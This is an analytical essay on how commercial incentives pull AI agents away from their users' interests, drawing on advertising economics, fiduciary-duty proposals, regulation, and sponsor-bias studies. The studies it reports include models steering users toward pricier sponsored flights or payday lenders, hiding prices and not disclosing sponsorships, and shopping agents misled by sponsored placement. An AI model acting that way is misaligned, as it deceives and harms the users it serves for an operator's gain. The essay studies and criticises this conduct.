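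Survey answers are safer for ranking a feed than for training a chatbot, because a recommender can only choose among posts that other people have written, which gives it fewer ways to exploit the survey. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings writes the text that users rate, so it can learn to flatter them. Authors who want their posts to be seen may still learn to write what readers feel they ought to approve of.

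An operator could guard against this by keeping one survey question out of the ranking formula and using it only to check the results. This check would need a great many answers. Two platforms told the workshop that they used overall satisfaction surveys this way, and both found that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably.

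## Who ensures that the agent serves the user when its operator profits from the gap?

An operator that knew its users' utility perfectly could still choose not to act on it. In the earlier example of three articles, showing the first instead of the third would raise the user's expected utility from −0.5 to 2.0, but the operator would lose three of every five clicks. Delayed ratings, better surveys and agents that are unsure of their goal can show an operator how to close this gap, but they do not give it a reason to do so.

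Edelman and colleagues describe how a user's interest is lost as each level of a business replaces it with a different measure. A person wants meaningful connection, but the recommender measures engagement, the company measures daily active users, and the market measures quarterly revenue. An agent can therefore do exactly what its operator intends and still harm the user.

### What each source of revenue rewards

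Suppose a company can build its shopping assistant in three ways. The quick version finds a suitable product in a few words. The drawn-out version gives the same advice but takes twice as long. The sales-driven version is as fast as the first but recommends more expensive products than people need.

Users like the quick version best. Each month 95% of its users stay, compared with 92% for the other two, so the average user stays 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 months with the quick version and 1/(1 − 0.92) = 12.5 months with the others. Users spend 600 minutes a month with the drawn-out version and 300 with either of the others. They buy $200 of goods a month through the sales-driven version and $100 through either of the others. The table shows what the company earns from an average user over the entire stay.

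| Source of revenue | Quick | Drawn-out | Sales-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, at 1 cent a minute | $60 | $75 | $37.50 |
| Subscription, at $20 a month | $400 | $250 | $250 |
| Commission, at 5% of purchases | $100 | $62.50 | $125 |

Advertising makes it more profitable to prioritize time over value whenever a design lengthens use by a larger factor than it shortens the user's stay. Here the drawn-out version doubles the minutes and shortens the stay by a factor of only 1.6. If users left after nine months, that version would earn $54, and an advertising-funded company would also prefer the quick version.

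The subscription favours the quick version here only because users leave when the service gets worse. If the drawn-out version were a companion chatbot that people found hard to give up and kept for 25 months, it would bring in $500. A flat fee rewards whatever keeps people paying, including habit and a hard-to-find cancel button. Since every answer costs money to compute, a flat fee can also tempt a company to give shorter answers than the user needs.

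A company that earns commission gains from longer conversations only if they lead to more sales. Commission mainly gives the company a reason to recommend expensive products and sellers who pay higher commission. It could remove much of this incentive by charging every seller the same flat fee per sale. It would then have no reason to prefer one product to another, though it would still want the user to buy something.

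Advertising also involves a second agent, which picks the advertisement. Burr and colleagues describe how Google's advertising network holds an auction in the milliseconds before a page loads, based on what each advertiser will pay and the chance that this user will click. Suppose a lender offers $5 per click and the user has a 1% chance of clicking, while a budgeting app offers $1 and the chance is 3%. The lender's advertisement would earn Google an average of 5 cents each time it is shown, and the app's 3 cents, so the agent shows the lender's, although the user is three times as likely to click on the app's.

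### Assistants with a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 language models respond when an operator asks them to favour its sponsors. Each model played a booking assistant for a company that earns extra commission from certain airlines. Its instructions encouraged it to prioritise those airlines but left the decision to the model. When a user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between two flights, one of them sponsored and nearly twice as expensive. Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

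Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the leading models of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

In a second test, the user asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1, when reasoning, brought up the sponsored alternative more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, but models that mentioned the alternative hid its price in 21% of cases on average and did not disclose the sponsorship in 65%. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models least inclined to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship when it mentioned a sponsored flight. A user who mistakes a paid recommendation for neutral advice will overestimate its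 worth, which counts as deception in Burr and colleagues' scheme.

The models also treated rich and poor users differently. They recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time when the user's message suggested a high-status job and 49% when it suggested a low-status one. Wu and colleagues represent the cost of a ticket to the user as its price divided by the user's wealth, so an extra $700 matters less to a surgeon than to a cleaner. They then treat the assistant as maximising a weighted sum:

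Assistant's utility = β × user's utility + γ × company's utility

Most models adjusted their recommendations to the user's wealth. They responded less consistently when Wu and colleagues raised the commission from 1% to 10% or 20%, although some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that they could hardly recommend it more. The models seemed to be complying with a hint from the company more than pursuing its profit.

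The hint was enough to produce some very bad advice. In another test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for help, and the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested the lenders in at most 1% of trials, while the nine other models tested did so in at least 60%.

These users had asked for a recommendation, and many would not have known that the assistant had sponsors. Both facts count against the reply an operator could make, that a booking site may promote its partners, just as a shop may choose what goes in its window, and that a model that ignored operators' instructions would be useless to businesses.

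Even a well-meaning operator cannot rely on instructions alone. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

Users can defend themselves by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. Asking for the table reduced how often the open models recommended the sponsored flight from 46.9% to 1.0%, and how often the OpenAI models did so from 53% to zero. This works for people who suspect that they need it, provided the operator has let the assistant see the cheaper flight. It doesn't protect someone who asks for help with debts and doesn't know which alternatives to compare. In the debt test, the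 open models promoted a payday lender 96% of the time and the OpenAI models did so every time.

Maier and colleagues also show how easily an audit can go wrong. In their first attempt, the grading model ran out of space before producing a verdict, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations look like 4.7%.

A sponsored recommendation doesn't always leave people measurably worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which 2,012 people chose e-books, some of them sponsored at random. A chatbot that actively argued for the sponsored books led far more people to select them than prominent placement in search results did. When people were offered $1 in exchange for their book, those who had used the chatbot were not significantly more likely to accept. One e-book may be about as good as another, but a user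 who pays double for a comparable flight is worse off.

### Shopping in somebody else's marketplace

An agent that works only for its user still has to buy from websites whose owners have their own interests. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces, including ones for groceries, lodging and second-hand goods. Each task asked an agent to buy a product, such as the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements, and had exactly one best match. The agent faced each task in a neutral version of the marketplace and in a version that used eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, urgency messages and "drip pricing", which reveals part of the price only late in the purchase.

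Agents based on five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% in the other. The strongest agent, GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested each technique separately on that model, using 20 tasks that it always got right in a neutral shop. Sponsored placement cut its success rate the most, to 63%, while preferential ranking cut it to 75% and drip pricing to 83%. All eight techniques together cut it to 52%, so most of the harm came from controlling what the agent saw first.

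In one experiment, Li and colleagues moved a product that was not the best match to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agents looked at it in 45 of 60 trials and never bought it. Afterward, they looked at it in all 60 and bought it in 48. The agents were taking the same shortcut as a person who picks something near the top of a long list.

In small shops, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success against all eight techniques from 52% to 90%. But in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model with the same high reasoning setting succeeded in 90% of neutral trials and in none of the 50 others. In each of those 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

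These figures come from a hard case, in which the marketplaces never favoured the best product, though a real shop sometimes would. Buying the second-best laptop also counted as the same failure as buying the worst. The figures therefore measure how easily a shop can steer an agent, not how much the user loses.

Li and colleagues then made the agent write down the user's objective before browsing and check its choice against that objective before buying. In the large shop, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 0% to 80%. A good method can thus protect users from a marketplace if the agent's supplier wants it to.

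Sometimes the company that runs a marketplace also supplies the shopping agent. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) gives the example of Alexa for Shopping, which Amazon launched in May 2026. The agent recommends products based on a customer's shopping history and can buy from other websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether Amazon's advertising relationships affect the recommendations.

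### What have chatbot companies promised?

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promises that advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it will label advertisements and keep them separate from the answers, and that it will not sell users' data to advertisers. It also promises not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and to put users' trust and experience above revenue.

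OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February, on its free plan and cheapest paid plan, and by August had extended them to eight more countries. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to advertisements. Someone looking for recipes might see an advertisement for meal kits. Users of the free plan can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages a day.

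This arrangement is better than the one Wu and colleagues tested, where the sponsor's interest shaped the answer. But OpenAI still has the incentive in the first row of the revenue table, because longer and more frequent conversations create more room for advertisements. Only its promise not to optimise for time spent prevents it from acting on that incentive.

OpenAI makes a similar commitment in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. That promise covers OpenAI's own products, so it does not stop a travel company from building a booking assistant on the same model and giving it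 a list of sponsors. OpenAI adds that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

Anthropic has decided not to put advertisements in Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even separate, labelled advertisements would give the company a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that such incentives tend to expand once introduced. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why, likewise says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because they benefit and not because they feel compelled to. It lets businesses that deploy Claude restrict what it does for users but not turn it against them.

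Anthropic is describing a competitor's business model, and its own subscriptions reward it for retaining users, whether they stay because the agent is useful or because they depend on it. Its prediction that advertising will expand has some support. *OpenAI is testing more ads in ChatGPT* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported in October that the tests had grown to include display advertisements, but this does not show that ChatGPT's answers have changed.

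Outsiders have only begun to examine these promises. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) analyses on a large scale who sees the advertisements, but not whether they affect the answers. OpenAI reported in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the advertising, because users who do not notice a bias have no reason to lose trust.

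Researchers could run a better test by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting how often the answers favour current advertisers. They would have to ensure that both groups of accounts used the same model. Even then, they could not check the promise about time spent, because it concerns the reward used in training, which only the company can see.

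### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers also know more than the people they serve and could profit from misleading them. The law treats many such professionals as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies that collect personal data owe their users similar duties, as "information fiduciaries".

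Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman turned this idea into a design procedure in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The designer studies the system's context, identifies the people it serves and assesses their best interests. The designer must then make the system loyal to those interests and as careful as the context requires. An auditor can follow the same steps to check a finished system. Benthall and Shekman see this as a remedy for the weakness of consent, since few people understand the complex systems they agree to use.

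Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a version for AI agents. The duty would fall on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. They list four obligations:

- Disclose referral fees, revenue sharing and any other commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions.
- Do not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
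- Use the data that the agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else.
- Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as financial ones.

The second obligation affects the agent's objective. Suppose a booking agent maximises the user's utility plus γ times the commission. One hotel is worth 20 to the user and pays no commission, and another is worth 17 and pays 5. With γ = 1, the agent books the second, which scores 22. With γ = 0.5, the second scores only 19.5, so the agent books the first. The user can lose up to γ times the commission, so a strict duty of loyalty would require γ to be zero or let the commission decide only between hotels that are equally good for the user. A ban on "material" harm would allow a small γ.

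Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the best-known objection to Balkin's proposal in 2019. They argued that a company's directors already owe a duty to its shareholders, and cannot also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* makes the same argument about the large technology companies now building agents into their products.

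Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so if the law requires loyalty to users, shareholders have no right to profits made by breaching that duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that healthcare and finance companies already owe duties to patients and clients, which sometimes override their duties to shareholders.

The reply answers the legal objection, since companies can owe duties to people other than their owners. It is less convincing about business models. A bank that manages a client's savings can charge a fee and still invest them well, but a strict duty would require a social network that earns more from every extra minute of use to give up income whenever a user would be better off leaving. Its lawyers would press for a weaker reading. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* compares shopping agents to estate agents, who must choose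 between a seller who wants the highest price and a buyer who wants the lowest. By that standard, an agent that takes commission from sellers should not claim to work for buyers.

Genasci Smith and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by proposing a narrow duty. It would apply only when an agent acts on authority a user has delegated to it, and at first only in already regulated sectors, such as healthcare and finance. It would therefore cover an agent that moves someone's savings, but probably not a news feed, because users haven't legally delegated anything to it.

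Enforcement would be hard even within those limits. A traveller who pays $40 too much for a partner's hotel seldom finds out, and would not sue over $40. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report incidents in which an agent causes financial damage or seriously departs from its instructions. Such reports would more easily reveal an agent that empties an account than one that always picks a slightly worse hotel.

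### What does existing law require of the objective?

Legislators have mostly regulated what users see and which data an agent may use, and have left the choice of reward to the operator.

| Law | Main requirements | Effect on the agent's objective |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | No deceptive or manipulative interfaces on online platforms; the largest must offer a feed not based on profiling and reduce risks to users' well-being | Indirect: a platform may have to adapt its recommender to reduce a risk |
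| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No manipulative techniques, or exploitation of vulnerable people, that cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Rules out some ways of earning reward, but not the reward itself |
| California's law on addictive feeds (2024) | No feeds based on a minor's personal data without a parent's consent | Limits the data used for ranking |
| California's law on companion chatbots (2025) | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, a protocol for users at risk of suicide, and reminders for minors to take breaks | None |
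| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No unfair or deceptive commercial practices | None stated, though hidden steering might count as unfair |

The Digital Services Act comes closest to regulating a recommender's objective. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the European Union must assess whether their services seriously harm people's mental and physical well-being. If so, they must take reasonable steps to reduce the harm, which can include changing the recommender. The law does not specify what the recommender should maximise. The right to a feed without profiling will probably matter less, because few people change a default.

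The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. It covers techniques that aim to distort people's behaviour or have that effect, but only if they are "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, or work below the level of awareness. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers clickbait that an agent has discovered by trial and error. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes most everyday steering. Recommending an overpriced flight would hardly qualify, but recommending a payday loan to someone in financial distress might, especially as the Act separately bans exploiting a person's economic situation. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's intended use, so they can miss an agent that covertly favours whatever pays its operator a commission.

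California's law on addictive feeds defines such feeds by their use of personal data, and New York passed a similar law the same year. A company could comply by showing every teenager the same videos, ranked by total viewing time, which would still favor videos that keep people watching. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged the California law, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it.

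The companion chatbot bill, as introduced, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the service more. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. Under the final version, an operator must remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, but it may train the chatbot to make them want to stay.

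In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act without a new law. Its cases against AI companies have so far mostly concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer". Genasci Smith and colleagues think that its recent actions against manipulative web design could provide a basis for cases against agents that favour their operators. The Commission's guidelines also call for advertisers to disclose payments that affect the credibility of an endorsement, but it is unclear how the Commission will apply them to an agent that buys something without showing the user a recommendation. Breaking a public promise to consumers can itself be deceptive. OpenAI has committed not to optimise for time spent, so it could face a case if an investigator obtained its training records and found that it had done so.

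Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, published in June 2026 and still a discussion draft, would address the conflict of interest more directly. It would require providers of agents to register with the Commission and ban their agents from acting in ways that benefit the provider to the detriment of the user. Taken literally, that ban would cover any part of the alignment gap that exists because the operator profits from it.
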